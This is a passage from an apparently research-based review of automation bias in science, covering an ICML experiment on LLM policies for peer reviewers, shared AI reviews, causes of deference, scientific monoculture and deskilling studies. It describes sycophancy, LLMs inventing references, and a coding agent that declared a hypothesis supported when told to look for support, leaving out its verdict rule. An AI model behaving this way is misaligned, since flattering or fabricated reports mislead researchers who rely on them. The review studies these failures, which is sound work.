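The differences in acceptance, average score and average confidence could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for acceptance is about two percentage points either way. Reviews were 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings, so the area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer text.

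This comparison understates the contrast between the policies, because some reviewers of permissive papers were themselves under the conservative policy. To avoid this problem, the second randomisation assigned policies to reviewers. The organisers took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use, and randomly put 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

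| | Permissive minus conservative | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.002 | −0.067 to 0.071 |
| Confidence | 0.004 | −0.064 to 0.072 |
| Length, in characters | 199 | 44 to 354 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews | −0.007 | −0.112 to 0.097 |

Like the ICLR 2024 study, this one compares reviews of the same paper. But reviewers were randomly assigned a policy, so hurried or lenient reviewers should have been about equally common in both groups. Again, allowing LLMs made reviews a little longer and had almost no effect on scores or confidence.

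### How many reviewers followed the rules

Many reviewers ignored the conservative policy. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. It classified only 48.2% of the conservative group's reviews as entirely human-written, compared with 35.4% in the permissive group. The organisers' own checks flagged about 1.5% of all reviews under the conservative policy, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules.

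About two months after reviewing ended, 1,311 reviewers answered an anonymous survey. Of those under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited, such as drafting parts of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention.

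The detector found AI text in about half of the conservative group's reviews, more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using an LLM. Some reviewers may not have wanted to admit it, even anonymously. The survey also excluded reviewers the organisers had caught, and its respondents were unusually conscientious: 41% had won the conference's top reviewer award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. The detector may also have misclassified human writing, or text from a permitted grammar checker, as LLM output.

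Reviewers who explained their inappropriate use of LLMs often mentioned heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. By the checking rule, some reviewers with several papers and a deadline will accept an LLM's answer without looking further, because they have little time to check it and an error would do them little personal harm.

### How carefully reviewers checked the output

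Among reviewers who had used an LLM, 83.7% of 656 respondents said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". But 17.4% of 654 said they would hesitate to stand behind at least some substantive claims in the reviews they had submitted.

The survey did not ask reviewers without an LLM the same question. Peer reviewers often have to judge work slightly outside their field, and some may feel just as unsure about criticisms they wrote themselves. A survey also cannot establish how well people checked. One respondent admitted having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", but anyone influenced without noticing could not have reported it.

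The average reviewer probably gained less from using an LLM than the survey suggests. Among those who used one, 76.2% thought it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. In the randomised comparison, however, the permissive policy raised neither area chairs' ratings nor the confidence that reviewers reported on the form. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the survey and the comparison covered different groups of people and the policy changed behaviour for only some reviewers.

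About 76% also said they had saved time. If so, some may have spent less time reading the paper, which contains the evidence they would need to recognise a wrong claim from the LLM.

### From the effect of a policy to the effect of use

The experiment randomised policies, not LLM use. If a policy changes whether only a few reviewers use an LLM, it can have almost no effect on average scores even if the LLM strongly affects the scores those reviewers give. Suppose using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, and the permissive policy leads an extra 13 in every 100 reviewers to use one. The average score would rise by only 0.04 points, well within the experiment's margin of error.

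To estimate the effect of use, one can divide the effect of the policy by the difference in use between the two groups:

effect of use = effect of policy ÷ difference in the share who used an LLM

The answer depends heavily on how one measures use. The 95% interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071.

| Measure of use | Conservative | Permissive | Gap | Implied effect of use on the score |
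|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with AI text, according to the detector | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |

On a six-point scale, half a point could easily decide the fate of a borderline paper, while a tenth of a point seldom would.

Both calculations assume that the policy affected scores only by changing LLM use. That would be false if, for example, the ban also made people review more conscientiously. They also assume that the ban did not cause anyone to use an LLM who otherwise would not have. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to reviewers whose LLM use depended on the policy. It excludes those who would have used an LLM under any rule, who may rely on it most.

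The wider interval also assumes that the detector correctly identifies the use that matters. It probably misses a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain or assess the paper and then writes the review by hand. If the policy changed that kind of use more than it changed the text, 12.8 points is too small a divisor and the interval is too wide. Detector errors tend to have the same effect, because they shrink the measured difference between the groups. But the 12.8-point gap comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews and could plausibly be as small as 7 points, which would widen the interval to about one point in each direction.

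The narrower interval assumes that the survey respondents were honest and behaved like the randomised reviewers. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true, because reviewers under the ban had a reason to hide their use of language models, and many respondents had chosen their policy to suit their habits. Both problems would make the gap in the survey larger than the real gap among the randomised reviewers, so the interval of ±0.10 is probably too narrow.

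Adjusting only for the lengths of the scales, the gap of 0.14 points at ICLR 2024, on a scale from 1 to 10, corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's scale, which is within both intervals. The larger gap of 0.24 that Sharma and colleagues found corresponds to about 0.14, which is within the wider interval but not the narrower one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether LLMs made reviewers more generous or generous reviewers were more likely to use LLMs.

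An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If LLMs lead reviewers to give weak papers half a point too much and strong papers half a point too little, the average score stays the same while the reviews become less useful.

Peer reviewers' use of language models is an ambiguous case under the three tests for automation bias. GPT-4o clearly scored weak papers too high, but no study has recorded the models' output to reviewers and identified which claims in it were wrong. The evidence against a wrong claim was usually in the paper, although checking it could take hours. There was no sign in the ICML experiment that reviewers did better on average when the rules barred them from using LLMs.

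### When all reviewers see the same AI assessment

A conference can also provide an AI review. Fichtl and colleagues report that AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, gave every submission in its main track one clearly labelled AI review. An official review can be better than one a reviewer gets from a chatbot, but it creates a new risk if all the reviewers read it.

In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) argues that sharing an AI assessment with all reviewers can leave an editor with less information about the paper. An editor who already has the assessment gains from a human review only what it adds to that assessment. If the reviewers all start from the same assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same issues and overlook the same problems.

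A simple calculation illustrates the loss. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and each of two reviewers misses it with probability *p* = 0.4. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%. Each reviewer is as likely to catch the flaw as before, but it is nearly twice as likely that both will miss it.

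The editor may also become too confident. Suppose half of all papers have a serious flaw and reviewers never report one that isn't there. If neither reviewer finds a problem, the chance that the paper is flawed is about 14% if the reviewers' misses are independent and 22% if the misses are correlated. The editor would see the same two reports in either case.

The AI assessment should also help reviewers find flaws, which can make up for the correlation. In this example, it would have to reduce each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw from 40% to about 25% to bring the joint risk back to 16%.

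| Who sees the assessment | Chance that each reviewer misses the flaw | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 40% and 40% | 16% |
| Both, if it does not help them | 40% and 40% | 28% |
| Both, if it helps | 25% and 25% | 16% |
| One reviewer, if it helps | 25% and 40% | 10% |

Giving the assessment to only one reviewer works best here, and Gans argues that this can be true more generally. If both reviewers see the assessment, the correlation of 0.5 means that when one misses the flaw, the other misses it at least half the time, whereas a reviewer without the assessment misses it only 40% of the time.

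These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may miss much more. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If people nearly always miss a type of flaw that an AI can find, the benefit of sharing the AI's report could outweigh a lot of correlation. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* summarises a second model in which AI can also help, if its assessment is reliable enough and the process limits over-reliance and anchoring.

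Reviewers who work separately may already be consulting the same model privately, which complicates the choice. In the ICML survey, ChatGPT accounted for 53% of the tools that reviewers named. Gans argues that an official assessment can help if reviewers use it in place of private tools that make similar errors, although giving it to one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both.

Waiting until the reviews are in, as in the ICLR feedback trial, would prevent reviewers from anchoring on the AI's assessment. But Gans points out that even a late report can change what people investigate if they know in advance what it will cover. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the statistics may skip them. If the AI then misses an error, the reviewer won't have looked for it either, despite writing the review before seeing the AI's assessment.

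Journals could measure the correlation between AI-assisted reviewers by randomly varying how many reviewers see the AI assessment and comparing how often the reviewers disagree. Gans notes that this doesn't require knowing how good the papers are. None of the trials at ICLR and ICML reported such a comparison, so the correlation is unknown.

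## Why researchers defer to machine outputs

The seven cases differ in how well they meet the three tests for automation bias and in how much they show about its causes. Research software has two rows in the table because the results for gene names and brain imaging differed.

| Case | Was the output wrong? | Was contrary evidence within reach? | Would less weight on it have helped? | Main type of error | Evidence on cause |
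|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names | Yes | Yes, in a minute or two | Yes | Omission | Weak: surveys of published files |
| Brain imaging | Yes | Not for most users before 2016 | Only with a better method to hand | Commission | Strong on the software's faults, weak on users' reasons |
| Autonomous laboratory | Partly | Yes, for specialists | Little evidence | Commission | Weak: one project, no comparison |
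| Data labelling | Yes for grammar, unclear for interpretation | Yes for grammar | Yes for grammar, unclear for interpretation | Commission | Strong: experiments with comparison groups |
| Systematic reviews | Sometimes | Yes, in the source paper | Not on average | Both | Fairly strong on accuracy, weak on missed errors |
| Code checking | Unknown | Yes, within a day | Possibly | Omission | Randomised, but several explanations fit |
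| Reference lists | Yes | Yes, in a minute | Yes | Commission | Good on the role of LLMs, weak on authors' reasons |
| Peer review | Often, with older models | Usually, but at a cost of hours | No sign of it on average | Unclear | Strong on policies, weak on use |

The cases of gene names and references meet the three tests most clearly, but the evidence for them is counts of published errors, and it is hard to infer from these what the researchers were thinking. The best experiments show how a tool or a policy changed people's behaviour, but often don't establish whether the machine was wrong. The study of students who corrected a parser's grammatical labels comes closest to showing both the change in behaviour and the machine's errors. None of the cases isolates a single cause of deference, so each proposed cause has to be judged by how well it fits all of them.

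### The cost of checking

If the checking rule is right, people will check less when checking takes more time or skill, and several cases fit this. People checking emissions data caught most misspelled numbers but missed most errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Most users of brain-imaging software had no practical way to measure its false-positive rate. Reviewers extracting data, who could compare a number with its source in seconds, did at least as well with a machine as without one.

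But researchers also skipped checks that took almost no effort, such as sorting a gene list or searching for a title. The effort a check takes may matter less than how it compares with the effort of accepting the output. A one-minute search adds little to an afternoon in the library, but it can double the time it takes to get a reference from a chatbot. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people asked an AI for help more often when each request cost them less. LLMs produce references, code and arguments with very little effort from the user, but evaluating them still takes expert time, a mismatch that Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) discuss in *The Socratic PAUSE*.

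### Rare errors

People may stop looking for errors that they seldom find, and this is partly reasonable. If 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a researcher who carefully checks 50 of them has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no errors, and would then be right to lower their estimate of the error rate. Attention may also lapse without this reasoning.

Researchers may defer to a tool because it is rarely wrong. The gene-name errors fit this explanation, because a few wrong entries were scattered among thousands of correct ones. Other cases don't fit it. Errors were common in the risk-of-bias ratings that two clinicians checked, and poor fits were common among the A-Lab's products, yet many of both went unnoticed. In the 1999 flight experiment, students thought the aid was less reliable than it was and still neglected the gauges. None of the seven cases followed the same people as a tool's error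 rate fell, which would be a proper test of the explanation.

Reduced vigilance does not always cause harm. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and users who used to catch 60% of the errors stop checking. The share of outputs with an uncaught error still falls, from 4% to 2%. The change is harmful if the remaining errors are much more serious, or if readers rely on checks that no longer happen.

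### Anchoring on a first answer

Anchoring has the best experimental support of the proposed causes. Students who corrected a parser's output left many of its mistakes in place, and people coding conversations about vaccines chose GPT-4's labels far more often when they saw those labels first.

Both results could also come from saving effort, since approving a label is easier than thinking of one. In the vaccine experiment, however, coders with suggestions spent longer on each quote, although they also had to rate the suggestions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes comparing a display that starts with the AI's verdict with one that shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgement first. This comparison would still not isolate anchoring, because the two displays also require different amounts of work.

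Anchoring explains other cases less well. Excel changed gene names without first showing researchers a suggestion they could anchor on. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews had only slightly higher scores than other reviews of the same papers, even though GPT-4o's own scores were much higher.

### Fluent text

LLMs write confident, well-organised prose whether or not the content is right. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that researchers can mistake this fluency for evidence. In the opinion article *Who Do You Trust More*, Hong and Drew (2026), of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, consider early-career scientists especially vulnerable because they are still learning to evaluate ideas.

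Researchers could trust an LLM's fake references, for example, because they look real. A correct format, a real journal and plausible page numbers used to be reasonable signs that an author had at least seen a record of the paper, but an LLM can produce all of these for a paper that does not exist. Surface features also swayed readers in the NeurIPS experiment, who gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

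Yet people also defer to machine outputs that contain no prose, such as brain maps, diffraction fits and the bare labels that the coders of the vaccine conversations followed. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but a survey cannot show which caused the other. A better test of the effect of wording would show people the same errors in polished and clumsy prose and compare how many they caught.

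### Agreement with the user's hypothesis

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how this could build up over a long exchange. A researcher suggests a tentative idea, the model elaborates it, and the researcher includes the elaboration in the next prompt as if it were established.

A researcher could become overconfident by treating a model's agreement as evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and assumes that the model is twice as likely to agree with a true hypothesis as with a false one. After the model agrees once, the researcher's estimate should rise to 67%. If the researcher counts two more rounds of agreement as fresh evidence, the estimate reaches 89%. But if the model would have agreed whether or not the hypothesis was true, its agreement is not evidence and the estimate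 should still be 50%.

The evidence that this happens to people comes from settings outside science. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite experiments on personal advice in which agreeable responses made people more convinced that they were right.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined how prompts affect an agent's conclusions. They had Claude Code and Codex each analyse survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When a prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration viewpoint, they changed some of their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed the same. When explicitly told to look for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely changed. It mostly omitted the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

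A researcher who gives such an instruction knows what they asked for, so following it is closer to obedience than sycophancy. The result from the milder prompt is somewhat reassuring, since human analysts' views were associated with their conclusions in the same data. But the agents worked alone, so the study does not show how a researcher would react to a model that agreed with them.

None of the seven cases includes a record of whether a model endorsed its user's hypothesis, and Excel and the brain-imaging packages could not have endorsed one. Sycophancy could plausibly contribute to fake references. Authors often want a source for a claim they have already written, and a model that always supplies one gives them no sign that the evidence may not exist.

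### Losing track of where claims came from

During a long project, a finding from a paper, the researcher's interpretation of it and a model's suggestion can merge into one explanation. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this loss of provenance. They use the term verification debt for the checks still outstanding on a claim that researchers have already begun to use, and loss of provenance makes those checks harder to complete.

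Topaz did not notice that a chatbot had added a reference to his text, some gene files no longer showed the original names, and the A-Lab researchers took a database's "theoretical" label as evidence that a compound was new.

However, a record of sources only helps people see what to check, and they must also want to check it. Coders in the vaccine experiment adopted suggestions at a high rate even when a note identified them as coming from AI.

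### Responsibility spread over many people

Authors may expect reviewers to catch mistakes, while reviewers assume that the authors have checked, and both trust the tool's developers. Suppose a person with sole responsibility for checking would catch 60% of errors. If an author, a reviewer and an editor each rely on the others, and each catches only 20%, together they would catch about 49% (1 − 0.8³), which is less than the one person would catch alone.

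Fake references got past several expert reviewers per paper at NeurIPS, and brain-imaging researchers mostly kept the cutoffs that software developers had chosen. But Zhao and colleagues found more non-existent references in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by large teams. If sharing responsibility among authors were the main problem, large teams should do worse. They may do better because more people could notice a fake reference, although they also differ from small teams in field and experience.

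### When skipping a check pays

The checking rule compares the cost of a check, *c*, with the loss it prevents on average. But an author bears only part of the loss from a published error. If *s* is the author's share, a check is worthwhile for the author when

*e* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*

and worthwhile for everyone together when *e* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Between these two thresholds, an author who cares only about their own time will skip a check that the field needs.

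Suppose a paper has a 5% chance of containing a fake reference. Checking the whole reference list takes 40 minutes and catches a fake 95% of the time. If a fake goes uncaught, the author loses an average of 4 hours to corrections and embarrassment, and readers lose a total of 30 hours.

| | For the author | For everyone, including the author |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught fake | 4 hours | 34 hours |
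| Average loss the check prevents | 11 minutes | 97 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Is the check worthwhile? | No | Yes |

By skipping the check, the author saves an average of 29 minutes, while the author and readers together lose 57.

An author who leaves a reference unchecked because others would bear some of the loss from an error may have judged the risk correctly, so the choice is not a bias in the psychological sense. Making the author bear the whole loss could separate incentives from bias. Someone who was only responding to incentives would start checking, while someone who trusted the tool too much might still see no need. Even without bias, the published paper presents the reference with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and readers cannot tell that the author never checked it.

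Incentives help explain why researchers so often skip easy checks. They are also consistent with the ICML survey, in which some reviewers said they would hesitate to stand behind claims in their own reviews. Too much trust in the machine doesn't fully explain why people submit claims they doubt.

Researchers can also use the time they save on checking to write more papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural-science papers and found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users still had an advantage in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers, but productive researchers may still have been more likely to adopt AI. Most of the data also predate LLMs.

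### Messeri and Crockett's argument

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, are concerned with a broader problem than errors in individual outputs. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), they argue that trust in AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They begin with four roles that scientists imagine for AI:

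| Role | What AI would do | Problem it would solve |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Search and summarise the literature, and suggest hypotheses | There is too much to read |
| Surrogate | Generate data, for example by simulating human participants | Data are slow or expensive to collect |
| Quant | Analyse large and complex datasets | Human analysts cannot cope with the volume |
| Arbiter | Judge papers and predict which findings will replicate | Reviewers are overworked and biased |

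The argument then proceeds in five steps:

1. These roles promise to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity, so scientists are likely to trust AI as they would an expert colleague. Experiments have found that people trust AI more for tasks that seem objective, require deliberation or are difficult.
2. People who rely on someone else's knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. For example, people who search the internet for explanations overestimate what they know themselves. Scientists who use AI may therefore suffer from an **illusion of explanatory depth**, believing that they understand a phenomenon better than they do. A model that predicts an outcome accurately may reveal little about what causes it.
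3. AI makes some kinds of research cheaper and faster, so those kinds will multiply. Questions that are hard to put into numbers will lose ground, which creates a "monoculture of knowing". Scientists may then have an **illusion of exploratory breadth**, mistaking the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing.
4. AI reflects the viewpoints in its training data and those of its developers. If it replaces people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, the result is a "monoculture of knowers". An **illusion of objectivity** hides the loss, because scientists believe that AI has no viewpoint or can represent every viewpoint.
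5. A less varied science is less inventive and more vulnerable to shared errors, and the illusions make the problem hard to notice.

The argument holds even when the AI is right. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem related to prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Independent researchers reported that it compiled within hours, but they expect understanding it may take years. Relying on such a proof can be entirely reasonable, but a mathematician who felt they understood the result because a computer had checked it would have the first of these illusions.

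Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when researchers use AI for routine tasks or for code they could have written themselves. But they think even competent users could contribute to a monoculture, because their productivity would encourage others to work the same way. Crockett, who uses machine learning in her own research, said in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that an error in a model used across many fields could have widespread effects.

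### Objections and later tests

Much of the evidence for the first two steps comes from students and the general public. Scientists may be better at judging what they understand within their own fields, and Messeri and Crockett list the effect of expertise as an open question. They also acknowledge that some of these illusions are not unique to AI and that any new method can create a monoculture. Hardwig argued that scientists already depend on much work they do not understand.

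The benefits of a monoculture may also outweigh its harms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that using one algorithm for many decisions is less harmful than critics suppose. They accept that several different algorithms provide better information than one if all are about equally good. This objection to monoculture is much weaker if the shared tool is much better than the alternatives.

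Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to explore when shared advice does harm. In their model, a research strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depends on *K* of the others. For example, the best software for predicting a drug's effects may depend on which patients will take it. The quality of a strategy is the average value of its choices:

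quality = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where *v*₁ is the value of the first choice, given the *K* choices that affect it, and so on. Simulated teams try to improve by changing one choice at a time, copying a more successful neighbour or asking an AI that can advise on only some of the choices.

When the AI gave every team the same advice, the community benefited only if the AI's part of the problem was largely separate from the rest and the teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions. These results come from a model, which includes no data on which conditions hold in real laboratories.

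Studies of published papers conflict on whether science is narrowing. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers, apparently because they clustered in areas with plenty of data. However, AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so this does not show that whole fields became narrower. Papers that share a method may also look alike by this measure even if their subjects vary.

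Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for changes across whole disciplines by measuring how much pairs of papers overlapped in their words and technical terms. They used 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic variety barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before LLMs. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of this change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licensing statements. Two random papers have very little in common, so this measure could miss narrowing within a specialised field.

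Alizadeh and colleagues compared the coding agents' methods with those of human research teams that had analysed the same data. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. The one sign of uniformity was that both agents seemed to combine the survey questions into an overall measure in a more standard way than people did.

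These results count against a rapid collapse in variety, but Messeri and Crockett were predicting what would happen if AI came to dominate research, and those effects may take longer to appear. The studies also measured only topics and methods, not whether scientists overestimate how much they understand or how widely they are searching. These illusions are central to Messeri and Crockett's argument and remain largely untested among scientists.

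### Losing the skill to check

People who hand work to a machine get less practice at it, and may become slower and worse at finding the machine's mistakes. In the first section's example, a two-hour check that caught 60% of errors was worthwhile if more than 3.3% of outputs were wrong. If the same check took three hours and caught 40%, it would be worthwhile only if more than 7.5% were wrong. The less skilled researcher would therefore have good reason to check less often, and would get even less practice.

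Evidence on whether AI use erodes skills is easy to misread. Trattner points out that someone who does worse after losing access to a tool has not necessarily lost a skill. Similarly, people who practise with AI may learn less than those who practise alone but still improve.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o, and then tested them without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.01) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them on their own, which probably gave them useful practice.

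How people used the assistant may matter. Participants who relied on it to write or debug their code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked for explanations or only about concepts scored 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, and each group had two to seven people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that there was no formal test of where the effect was concentrated.

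Larger experiments found similar results on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people in three experiments, two of them on fractions. In the better controlled of those two, people who had practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems after losing access to it, compared with 77% for those who had never had it (*p* = 0.019). GPT-5 users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, people who requested help also did worse afterwards, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

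It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after.

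This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, so those differences do not seem to explain it.

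A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
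| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish estimate, 0.69, is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

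The programming experiment is the most relevant to scientists. A doctoral student learning a statistics package is much like a programmer learning a new library, and debugging is similar to the work of the teams that checked published code. But the quiz came straight after a session of at most 35 minutes, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last through years of training. The endoscopy results apply less well to research, because spotting polyps is a quick visual task that doctors repeat every day, whereas checking a method or an argument depends more on knowledge and reasoning.

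Trattner reviews other studies that are closer to scientific checking in some ways, and their results are mixed. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people judged claims better with AI help but showed no detectable improvement without it. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks, although the study had no comparison group without AI. Karny and colleagues found that AI help improved performance in a decision-making task, and they detected no loss of skill afterwards.

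## What raises and lowers deference

Experiments that change one condition at a time can test some of these explanations. In most of these experiments, doctors, pilots or students do short tasks with a known answer, such as rating a scan. The experimenters also usually make the machine err far more often than a product in use would. The results are therefore better evidence of which conditions affect deference than of how many errors researchers would accept.

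### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

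In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a real software product that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with its marks and once without. Ten of the scans contained a false mark.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
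|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| False aneurysms firmly dismissed, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| False aneurysms firmly dismissed, with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |

Experience reduced deference in both studies, but while the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed by the false aneurysms, those in the mammogram study still misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study has the better baseline, because the same readers judged the same arteries without help, but it had only three readers at each level of experience. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms given right suggestions with mammograms given wrong ones, so some of the errors may have come from images that were hard to rate regardless of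 the suggestion.

The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study also gained the most from the software, with the share of real aneurysms they found rising from 69% to 100%. In practice, experience matters more when the machine is wrong more often. If its suggestions were wrong on 30% of mammograms, very experienced radiologists would be about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than inexperienced ones. If only 2.3% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists' accuracy on each type of image stayed the same, the gap would be about 3 points.

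That lower error rate comes from a randomised trial with a working tool, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120 (10%, or 0.2% of all assisted readings), the user did worse by adopting the error.

Confidence can raise or lower deference to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Those who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. Reviews of the wider literature don't find a consistent pattern for experience. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies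 in which experienced clinicians often, but not always, gained less from AI.

Radiologists gain experience by reading thousands of similar images, but few researchers have that kind of practice with the tasks they give to an LLM. They often use an LLM because a method or a literature is unfamiliar to them. A senior biologist who asks for help with an unusual statistical model may be closer to an inexperienced radiologist than to an expert one.

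### Training and warnings

People trained in how LLMs fail can still be misled by LLM errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

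| | Sound advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Three of the cases were the same in both groups, so the loss in the other three was probably about twice the overall loss, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If only those who consulted it could be misled, the errors lowered their scores by about 40 points in the affected cases.

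The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show that the course was useless. An older experiment, which Skitka describes in her report to NASA, compared types of training. In this follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the aid failed as often as before.

| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
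|---|---|
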